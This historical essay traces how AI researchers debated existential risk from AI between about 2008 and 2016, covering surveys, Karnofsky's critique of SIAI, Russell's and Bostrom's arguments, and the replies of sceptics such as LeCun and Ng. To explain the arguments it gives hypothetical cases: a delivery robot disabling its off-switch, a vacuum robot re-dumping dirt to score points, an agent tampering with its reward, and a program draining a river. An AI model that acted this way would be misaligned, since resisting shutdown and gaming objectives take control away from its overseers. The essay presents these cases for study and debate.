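Some of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. William Uther wrote that trouble with AI would be "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'". In the old story, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot stop it and floods the house. Uther found such cases less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone. Readers who commented on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3* agreed with his comparison but did not find it reassuring. They had feared this kind of accident all along, and they thought Kruel's emails should have made that clearer.

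Other people declined to answer. A roboticist said he was not a futurist. One expert was willing to talk in a bar but not in public. Another called speculation about AI a waste of time, saying the field was at an impasse and needed a new Newton or Einstein.

These refusals are one reason not to treat the medians as the field's opinion. Someone who thinks "human-level AI" is meaningless, as Hayes did, gives no date and so isn't counted in the median. Another reason is how the interviewees were chosen. Kruel asked LessWrong readers to name researchers they were afraid of, which would favour those with ambitious projects. AI Impacts sorted 27 of the interviewees by occupation and found 10 AGI researchers and 13 other AI researchers, though people working openly on AGI were a tiny part of the profession.

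The wording of the extinction question also makes the answers hard to interpret. Kruel defined "badly done" AI as AGI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved to be harmless. Nobody knew how to prove that, so the definition covered practically any self-modifying AGI. An answer of 1% was therefore a guess about what would happen if people built one, and someone who thought they never would might still give a high number. Kruel also revised his questions twice after asking LessWrong readers for suggestions, as he explains on the discussion page of *Interview series on risks from AI*. A later version set a limit of a hundred years. The answers show that serious researchers held views as far apart as Hayes's and Dyer's, but not how many held each.

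### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The philosopher Vincent Müller, then at FHI, and Bostrom ran a larger, anonymous poll between late 2012 and the spring of 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies (31%), which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents estimated when it would arrive, how likely machines were to greatly surpass people within 30 years of its arrival, and the probability of each of five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

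| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Of which existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
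| 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

People have quoted the bottom row of the table for the longest time, because they could present it as the experts' estimate. It gives human-level AI by about 2040, and an 18% chance of existential catastrophe if it came. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people in the first two groups, all of whom had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Members of the AGI group were already committed to the view that general AI was worth pursuing. The most cited authors are a better guide to mainstream opinion, and their average for catastrophe was 8%.

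That 8% is a mean, which a few high answers can pull up even if most are near zero. It also assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and 71 of the 100 most cited authors did not reply. The figure is difficult to reconcile with the AAAI panel's description of scientists as comfortable. But a researcher can call catastrophe improbable and still give it an 8% chance, so the two results may differ more because of how the organisers asked than because of what researchers believed.

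Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics had not answered their questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, had refused, saying that the questionnaire was biased and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the list of most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two highly cited authors among them expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their group's average, which slightly eases the worry, but two answers are far too few to settle it. The invitation also named Bostrom's forthcoming book, which had the word "Dangers" in its title, so recipients could guess what sort of project they were contributing to.

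Older polls that Müller and Bostrom collected suggest that opinion had long been divided. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. He asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 respondents thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. People with either view had little reason to spend time on existential risk.

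### Those nobody had asked

People may answer a questionnaire about a subject they have never thought about, so Krueger's memories of Montreal are a useful check on such answers. The first time he remembers the topic coming up, he was having drinks with people from his laboratory, and one of them asked what would happen after AI became superhuman. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and that it was hard to predict what came next. They looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a system would probably have grand ambitions and better uses for the planet's matter, but he believes they still thought he was crazy when he had finished.

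Most of all, Krueger noticed that his labmates were surprised he had a view at all. They did not seem to have spent much time on such speculation. He wrote this more than a decade later, about one laboratory, after years of arguing with his colleagues on the subject. If his memory is right, though, his labmates' lack of concern is not evidence about the merits of the arguments, because they had not considered them. The AAAI panellists, by contrast, had reviewed some of the literature before they dismissed it.

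### Why the early proponents had little credibility

Part of the problem was AGI's poor reputation. The founders of AI had promised human-level machines within a few decades and had not delivered them. Müller and Bostrom wrote that by 2012 general AI was only a long-term guiding idea for most researchers, who worked on specific problems, and that just "a small minority" pursued it directly. In their survey, they left the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" out of the definition because they expected such words to put some respondents off or to link the survey with a particular camp. Legg had called the topic almost taboo in 2008, and scientists who would not discuss whether AGI was possible were not going to discuss its dangers.

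The advocates' careers did not help their standing with AI researchers. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was an academic AI researcher, and Luke Muehlhauser, who was running SIAI by 2012, had joined it as a research fellow only the year before. When Muehlhauser published a written dialogue with the AGI researcher Pei Wang, one LessWrong reader read Wang's replies as a polite way of calling SIAI crackpots. The low opinion was sometimes mutual. Another reader told Kruel that experts on narrow AI had little authority on AGI, so their answers should not count for much.

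The idea's association with Kurzweil and science fiction also counted against it. Horvitz and Selman discussed Kurzweil, popular novels and robot films in the same few paragraphs as the intelligence explosion. Hayes blamed Kurzweil by name for "uninformed fantasies" about AI. SIAI had helped create this association through the Singularity Summit.

Finally, sceptical computer scientists had very little technical work to read. In the emails that GiveWell published in 2011, Tallinn said he would like to see more tools for making AGI safer, and suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a system down if it behaved abnormally. Two years later, in the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky was still planning to describe the open problems in Friendly AI, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. Without a stated problem, researchers could not solve part of it or show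 that it was ill-posed.

Some researchers were exceptions, including Looks, who worked at Google. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, included about three and a half pages on Friendly AI and the risks of AI. Nobody measured how much each of these reasons mattered, and researchers who found the arguments weak would have stayed away anyway.

### Holden Karnofsky's critique of SIAI

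The most thorough criticism of SIAI came from Karnofsky, a charity evaluator at GiveWell. He had no background in AI research, but he had read most of what SIAI published and talked at length with its supporters, which few AI researchers had done. In 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that he did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for donors, and that he would attend that year's Singularity Summit to learn more. He published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012.

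Karnofsky first argued that SIAI's plan would be dangerous even if it went well. He imagined its staff building a vastly superior AGI, writing down a goal they believed to be Friendly, and having 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the proof that it was safe. He put the chance of disaster after they switched it on at more than 90%. The proof could be wrong, it could rest on the wrong idea of safety, or the AGI's model of the world could have a flaw that showed only after it had begun to change things. He noted that cryptographers still made such mistakes after decades of practice, and he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

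He then developed the argument he had put to Tallinn the year before. He now called a program that only displays its best plan a "tool", and one that carries the plan out an "agent". He argued that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that a tool has no goal of its own and so no motive to deceive its user. People could study a tool AGI's reasoning and safely test any goal they might later give to an agent. Karnofsky complained that SIAI assumed an AGI would be an agent. People often referred him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, but Omohundro had built the assumption into his definition, calling a system an artificial intelligence only if it had goals and acted on them.

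His third objection was that SIAI's scenario depended on too many things all being true. It assumed a sudden jump to AGI, but ordinary AI tools might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He therefore expected SIAI's work to have no effect or, if it had any, to increase the risk of extinction by encouraging people to build agents.

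Karnofsky criticised the organisation just as harshly. He thought it published little for its size and should have won more impressive endorsements, given the importance of its claims. Supporters pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had heard both speak at the Summit and thought they disagreed with SIAI. SIAI's supporters seemed to him to attribute disagreement to other people's inferior rationality, and he saw no achievements that justified such confidence. He also mentioned the theft of $118,803 from SIAI in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

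Even so, he did not find the whole idea ludicrous, and he considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause for donors. He listed the more familiar doubts separately, such as whether AGI was close enough to matter and whether it would be so powerful, and wrote that he would have found SIAI's case strong if these had been the only objections. He advised donors who cared about the cause to set money aside for better organisations.

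After reading a draft, Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints, including the one about tools, were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described his reforms, which included having several people regularly check the bank accounts. He recalled that when he first phoned SIAI's advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky added that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

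Yudkowsky rejected the tool argument in a long essay, saying that "tool" was a reassuring English word for a program nobody had specified. Karnofsky's machine would need to understand what its user wanted, model the world, search for a plan without examining every possibility, and explain the result, and any of these steps could go wrong. He borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine, designed to value accurate predictions, replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease with nothing spent on treatment. He added that people could not simply check the machine's advice, since they might be unable to confirm that a recommended molecule would have the predicted effect.

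Yudkowsky also disputed that tools were the natural form of software. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, because asking a person each time would be too slow or too costly. A systems administrator commented that he routinely wrote programs to answer questions, then let them act with as little human input as possible once they proved reliable. Yudkowsky defended SIAI's failure to discuss the idea by noting that Minsky, Good, Vinge and Norvig had not proposed it as the obvious solution either. People regularly told him that SIAI had overlooked the answer, and each had a different answer in mind.

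This reply makes a stronger case that a safe tool is hard to build than it does against Karnofsky's comparison of tools with agents. Karnofsky had claimed only that tools were much safer than agents and let people experiment first, not that they were harmless. In a comment, Yudkowsky said he did not mean to completely deny a difference in safety, but he denied that the mathematics would be much easier to get right for a tool than for an agent.

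## Stuart Russell, "Superintelligence" and the first open letter, 2013 to 2015

Until 2013 the best-known people warning of existential risk from AI were philosophers, writers and programmers, whom AI researchers could dismiss as outsiders. This became harder when Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, began raising the subject publicly and directly with his colleagues. He had already touched on the risks in the standard AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig.

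In August 2013 Russell chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI in Beijing. Joanna Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, described it in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. The other speakers were Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI, Anders Sandberg of FHI, and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. They argued over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. One of the optimists said that disasters destroy only some groups of people, and Bryson answered that groups were getting bigger. As she remembers it, Russell wanted AI researchers to organise as scientists working on biological weapons once had, and to do better than the physicists. Thrun was extremely optimistic.

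The panel took place on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, and several speakers wondered whether people would go sightseeing instead. But the hall was full, fuller than for many of the main lectures, and Bryson concluded that the engineers at the conference really cared about the topic. The turnout is good evidence of interest, but not of how many attendees were worried.

### Russell's argument

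Russell published a short version of his argument in an online discussion at Edge.org in November 2014, and AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces its core. AI researchers try to build systems that make good decisions, and they judge a decision by how well its results score on an objective that a person supplies. Russell wrote that this objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He added that capable systems tend to protect themselves and gain resources, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

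Russell also argued that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the solution that best meets the objective may be very bad for them.

For example, suppose a valley's river carries 100 million litres of water a day, and the residents tell a program to grow as much food as possible. Each million litres a day sent to the fields adds 10 tonnes to the yearly harvest. The residents also want fish in the river, which need at least 30 million litres a day, but nobody writes this into the objective. The program controls two variables, the water sent to the fields and the water left in the river, but its objective depends only on the first.

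| What the program can do | Water to the fields (million litres a day) | Water left in the river (million litres a day) | Harvest (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the existing canals | 60 | 40 | 600 |
| Also run pumps at night | 85 | 15 | 850 |
| Find every way to move water | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

The residents would have preferred 700 tonnes and a living river. The weakest program leaves the fish alive only because it does its task badly, while the strongest gets the best score and leaves the riverbed dry. A wrong objective is therefore more dangerous in a more competent program. The residents could add the river to the objective, but a capable program might then drain the groundwater, which they had also forgotten to include.

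Russell claimed only that things left out of the objective would "often" end up at extreme values. A program has no reason to change those that don't affect the harvest, such as the colour of the pumps. But the more kinds of action a system can take, the more things it can use up in pursuing its objective.

In the slides for a January 2015 talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell tried to separate this argument from weaker ones. He assumed only that machines would make competent decisions, not that they would become malevolent. They could change the world through an internet connection, without an army of robots, since people already change it with words. He rejected the idea that machines have an IQ that rises with computing power, and expected them to become good at several narrow tasks before they had general intelligence.

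Russell also told his audience that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was imminent. He used a story from physics to answer those who thought it would never arrive. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how often experts are. AI's founders had made the opposite mistake when they promised human-level machines within a few decades.

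Russell wanted AI research to continue, but with the goal of building "provably" beneficial AI rather than AI in general. He compared this to fusion research, where containing the reaction is part of the work. He suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one method, in which a system infers what people want from what they do, so nobody has to write the objective down. A risk-averse system that remained unsure what people wanted would explore cautiously. Russell admitted that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that their values differ, which makes their behaviour a poor guide. But there was a vast amount of evidence about human behaviour, and even household robots would need to understand human values, so companies had a reason to work on the problem early.

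Russell was less sure about systems that only answer questions, which Karnofsky had called "tools" and recommended in 2012. He asked, but did not answer, whether a superintelligent system of this kind could exist without some agent inside it directing its computations.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists conditions that would have to hold before people lost control of an advanced AI system. The system would have to be an agent rather than a tool, and to reason about many areas of life. A narrower system that only read scientific papers and proposed experiments might transform the world first. An agent might also get a perfect score by tampering with its own reward instead of acting on the world. GiveWell still found the danger plausible enough to prepare for, given what was at stake.

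### The 2014 article and Bostrom's book

The warning reached a much larger public in April 2014, when Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in the Huffington Post. The Independent printed it on 1 May, with Hawking's name in the headline, as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a reference to a new film. The four scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

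They discussed autonomous weapons and lost jobs before turning to machines that repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term effect "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They argued that people would prepare if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, but were doing little to prepare for AI. They named four small institutes, including FHI and MIRI, as almost the only places doing serious research on the problem. They did not explain why a machine might be hard to control, so a sceptical reader had only their reputations to go on, and Russell was the only one of the four writers who worked on AI.

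Bostrom supplied the missing explanation a few months later in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015) says the book's three parts follow its subtitle.

In "Superintelligence", Bostrom compared ways of reaching superintelligence, including genetic enhancement of people and computer emulations of human brains, and concluded that AI was the most plausible. Software has the advantage that people can copy it, edit it and give it more memory.

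Much of the danger in the book depends on speed. Bostrom described the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. The effort comes mainly from human developers until what Bostrom called the "crossover point", after which it comes mainly from the system itself, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort. If the effort grows in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly.

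Bostrom did not rule out a slow rise to superintelligence, but he thought a fast or moderately fast one likely enough to take seriously. A single project might then get so far ahead that it could achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they were. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence to argue that catastrophe was the default outcome unless people designed the system's goals with great care.

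In the last part, Bostrom looked for ways to avoid this outcome and found that most of the obvious ones could fail. Brundage illustrates the problem with an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom also proposed that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with but of little practical use, because Bostrom hardly said which technologies he meant or how society could slow them down or speed them up.

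Brundage judged the book by far the best work on the subject. He thought Bostrom had refuted the assumption that people could go on ignoring the risk, but had not settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen. He gathered three objections to the idea of such an explosion, each challenging a different part of Bostrom's fraction.

Robin Hanson, who had already debated the point with Yudkowsky, thought that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, with "no one place to improve it", so he could not see how one project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, using funding as a measure of effort, found surprisingly little evidence that putting more effort into a technology speeds up progress much. Yoshua Bengio, a leader of the Montreal group that Krueger had joined, suspected that intelligence might face a wall of rapidly growing complexity. In Bostrom's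 terms, recalcitrance would rise steeply. Such a wall would also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Bengio added that nobody knew enough to make more than informed guesses.

These objections concern how fast and how far machines would improve, but Russell's argument about omitted values does not depend on either. Even so, the book did not win over most AI researchers. Krueger recalls that they widely criticised it and often dismissed it as "philosophy".

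### Musk, Gates and the press

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, both recommended Bostrom's book. In October 2014 Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", which journalists have quoted ever since. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reports that Russell opened a public lecture in Cambridge the following spring by remarking that the news had been full of dire warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates.

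None of these three was an AI researcher, and the attention they drew was partly hostile. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) responded to news reports of remarks by Musk and Hawking by comparing the fear of AI to a religion with superintelligence as its god. He argued that if small killer drones ever became common, it would make no difference whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them out, because society would have to control the drones either way.

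Brundage noticed that many articles claiming to refute Musk and Gates pointed out how limited existing AI was. This missed their argument, since Bostrom had allowed that highly intelligent machines might be decades away but thought making them safe would be hard enough to justify starting early.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group in the Boston area that Tegmark and others had started in 2014, brought the worried outsiders together with leading AI researchers. They met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the meeting. The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

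The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows how far the concern had moved from the edge of the field. Russell, Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee, along with Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2009. The attendees included Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden, who had been on that panel, as well as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Vinge and Musk. Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, took part in a discussion of law and ethics.

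The programme's four themes were the economy, the route to human-level AI, law and ethics, and the intelligence explosion, and not all the participants had come to discuss extinction. Those who expected superintelligence also disagreed about what to do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from reward, said in his talk that superintelligent machines would not be under human control and that people would inevitably become less important. He warned against trying to enslave the machines and wanted social and legal arrangements that would help the change go well.

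In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had called for careful study but felt no great urgency, and had thought the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years after the panel, he saw a change of opinion among "a good fraction of AI researchers".

He attributed this mainly to machine perception, which was starting to work after more than fifty years. AI researchers had developed methods for reasoning, searching and planning on the assumption that the machine would get information about its surroundings from some other source. Even the robot car that Thrun's team raced in 2005 drove "blind", in Selman's word. Once machines could see and hear, researchers could use these older methods in the real world.

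Selman credited much of this to deep learning. Its main ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed far more data and computing power to work, and many researchers had given up on them before then. Google, Facebook and Baidu were now investing on a scale the field had never seen. He still saw large gaps in what machines understood. For example, a machine told that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" needs common sense to work out that "it" refers to the table.

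He also saw no consensus on what to do. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 faced immediate dangers and could contain their experiments. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the technology behind them would be much harder, because self-driving cars need it too. He thought they were more likely to agree on building safeguards into AI systems, such as a separate program that monitors a running system.

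Selman had co-chaired the panel he was describing, so he was well placed to compare the two periods. But he gave no numbers, and his "good fraction" could mean a fifth of the field or half. He also recalled the panel as merely lacking urgency, whereas in 2009 he and Horvitz had reported overall scepticism, which is a stronger position.

### What the signatories endorsed

The institute released an open letter soon after the conference. According to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell drafted it and was the first to sign. He and the other signatories recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and referred to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls".

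The letter linked to a longer list of research topics, published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The paper begins with near-term questions about jobs, self-driving cars, weapons and privacy. It then distinguishes verification, which is checking whether engineers built the system right, from validity, which is whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can pass the first test and fail the second. If it can empty its container, it will keep dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

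The document discusses machines that surpass people at most mental tasks only in its later part. It argues that the chance of building them need not be high to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance, and that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible. The comparison supports a modest research budget, which is all the document requests, but does not estimate how likely such machines are or how likely they are to do harm.

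This moderate wording made the letter easy to sign. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* names Hawking, Musk, Norvig, DeepMind's founders and Yann LeCun among the signatories. LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, publicly played down the existential danger. When *AI Magazine* printed the letter, its editors counted nearly 7,000 signatures, many from AAAI Fellows, in a note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute now lists 11,251. Not all the signatories were AI researchers, so we can't use the total to estimate how many researchers were worried.

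GiveWell, whose staff attended the conference, was unsure whether the signatories meant to support research on loss of control. It saw such support as a reason to take the problem more seriously, but it also thought it would be worrying if they had signed without considering the risk, because they were the people best placed to examine it. This reasoning leaves out researchers who had thought about loss of control, found it far-fetched, and signed because they agreed with the rest of the letter.

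### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January 2015 the institute announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. The next day's press coverage was less sober. The Christian Science Monitor's headline was *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

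GiveWell put the yearly budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift would have paid for both for five years. Most of it was for technical research on AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or CSER (2015), which Musk advised. About 300 research groups had applied by the end of March. The institute chose 37 projects, with extra money from Open Philanthropy, a project that GiveWell had helped to set up. One was a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Another $1.5 million was for a research centre run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge.

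The grants gave university researchers a reason to work on AI safety whether or not they feared extinction. A large number of applicants, like a large number of signatures, is therefore weak evidence that researchers were worried.

### Why opinion changed

Deep learning probably did the most to change researchers' minds. It succeeded just before the change that Selman described, and he named machine perception as the main reason for that change. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then head of CSER, gave the same explanation in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), though he still thought human-level AI was at least decades away. Better image recognition shows that AI is advancing, but it does not make an advanced system any harder to control.

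Most of the arguments that AI could be dangerous were already years old. Wiener's dated from 1960, and Omohundro's from 2008, the year before the AAAI panel met. The panel had reviewed some of this literature and remained sceptical, so the arguments alone had not been enough. They may have become more persuasive once people could imagine building such machines. Russell also put them in terms of objectives and optimisation, concepts his colleagues used every day.

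Russell's reputation made it harder to say that the concern came only from outsiders. *Book Review*, a 2020 review of his later book *Human Compatible*, half-jokingly treats the book as proof that top scientists take AI safety seriously, and as better proof than a philosopher's work. Musk and Hawking could not offer this kind of support, and their fame did more to interest the public than to persuade researchers. Musk's donation does not explain the change Selman saw, because Selman described it before the institute announced the gift.

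Russell's standing also varied across the field. Krueger was delighted when Russell spoke out, but he remembers the deep learning researchers around him dismissing Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that machine learning had replaced. He says most of them did not want to hear about the risk.

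## What sceptical AI researchers argued, 2014 to 2016

Many of the researchers behind AI's progress in these years thought the warnings were wrong or came far too early. Journalists seeking a reply to Musk and Hawking often went to three of them: Yann LeCun of Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Andrew Ng, who had taught at Stanford and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. All three worked on deep learning, whose success had made the warnings easier to believe. Geoffrey Hinton also played down the danger at the time.

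### Too far away to plan for

Ng explained his view most fully in an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". A year later he put it more briefly at a conference, saying that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

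In the interview, Ng said he did not know how anyone could usefully work on a danger so far off. That is a better point than the short version, which sounds like a claim about when the danger will arrive. Karnofsky had told Tallinn much the same as Ng in 2011. Even Legg, who was worried, thought that people working on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things.

Ng cited machine translation as evidence that human-level AI was far off. Programs had processed nearly all the matching English and Chinese texts in the world but translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of that text. He concluded that people learn by a very different method, which researchers had yet to find.

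In *Les Enjeux de la Recherche en Intelligence Artificielle*, a text for his lectures at the Collège de France in Paris, LeCun wrote that machines were not yet as intelligent as a rat. He guessed that what they lacked was unsupervised learning, in which an animal or a child finds out how the world works by watching it and acting in it. He compared intelligence to a chocolate cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and learning from rewards as the cherry. Researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry, but not the cake. He wrote that learning to make it might take many years or several decades, and admitted that nobody really knew.

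Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who had by then left MIRI, disputed none of this in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He agreed with LeCun that any danger was probably at least a few decades away, and said that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along. This clears up a misunderstanding but doesn't settle Ng's objection, because both sides can agree that the machines are decades away and still disagree about whether work done now would be of any use.

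David McAllester, who had led the AAAI panel's subgroup on radical outcomes, argued instead from uncertainty about timing. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him recalling that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say human-level AI would arrive in between five and five hundred years. Because the range was so wide, McAllester thought it prudent to consider friendly AI already. But he also expected the first general systems to be safe, and thought researchers could test their ideas on them before more dangerous ones arrived. If he was right about that, Ng could safely wait. Alexander, a blogger who took the risk seriously, thought the real disagreement was between people who expected to deal with the problem when they came to it and people who feared a jump so sudden that there would be no time.

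The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared fears of runaway AI to seeing better car engines and expecting warp drives. In the same essay, excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), he recalled that it took thirty years to get from backpropagation, the method for adjusting the connections in a neural network, to deep learning. Many researchers in those years were sure that the method had no future, and Brooks thought they could easily have been right. This history is a reason to distrust any confident forecast about AI, including Ng's "hundreds of years".

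Only examples of useful early work could answer Ng's objection directly. Russell had proposed some, such as systems that infer what people want from their behaviour, and Musk's money was paying for 37 projects. Researchers could evidently find work to do, but nobody could yet tell whether the results would apply to machines people might build decades later.

### No drive to dominate

LeCun mainly objected that people were crediting machines with animal instincts. In his Paris text he wrote that humans want to survive, can turn violent when threatened and compete for resources because evolution gave them these drives. He saw no reason for intelligent machines to have them unless their designers built them in. Roger Schank, an AI researcher who also wrote for Edge, made the same point about household robots. He thought nobody needed to fear that they would form a union, because computers lack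 the human needs that sometimes make real servants annoying.

LeCun thought future machines would have pleasures, fears and moral values, partly programmed and partly learned, and that in a few decades researchers would have to work out how to align those values with human ones. Until then, machines would be intelligent without being autonomous. The computer in a car, for example, would only drive the car. He also expected progress to be gradual and public, because no organisation could solve the problem of intelligence alone.

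In February 2016 he added an engineering argument in a Facebook post that he marked as not really serious. He wrote that a machine could take over the world only if its designers made many stupid mistakes at once, and compared this to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. If someone did build a malevolent AGI, he argued, other people could build a specialised AI designed only to destroy it.

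Muehlhauser assumed that the part about specialised AI was a joke, and answered the rest. He said the worry was about instrumental convergence, in which a machine harms people only incidentally, while pursuing some other goal. He didn't know anyone who was worried about malevolent machines.

Suppose a delivery robot scores 1 point for delivering a parcel and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. A robot that picks the action with the higher expected score will disable the switch, although nobody gave it an instinct to survive. This is a reply to LeCun's claim that designers would have to build in such an instinct.

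It does not answer his comparison with the car. The designers could deduct 0.2 points for touching the switch. Disabling it would then earn only 0.8 points, so the robot would leave it alone. They could also put the switch out of the robot's reach. LeCun considered this ordinary engineering. But a more capable robot might have other ways to prevent a shutdown, such as talking its owner out of it or setting off when nobody is around, and any method the designers forgot to penalise would still earn a full point. So the dispute is about how well designers can foresee what a capable machine might do. Muehlhauser did not address that question in his short reply, and LeCun wrote only a few lines about bad design, which did not settle it.

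Three years later, in the magazine article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) still argued that AI never needed to evolve and so had not developed a survival instinct.

### Bigger brains and faster machines

Bengio doubted that more brainpower would lead to superintelligence. Krueger, then his student, most vividly remembers Bengio arguing in their discussions that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Krueger considers this a weak argument. It does count against the idea that more hardware is enough. But people are more intelligent than whales despite having smaller brains, so the organisation of a brain must matter more than its size, and AI researchers were looking for better organisation. Joscha Bach, a computer scientist writing for Edge, drew the opposite lesson from nature, noting that aeroplanes turned out not to be limited to the speed of the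 fastest birds.

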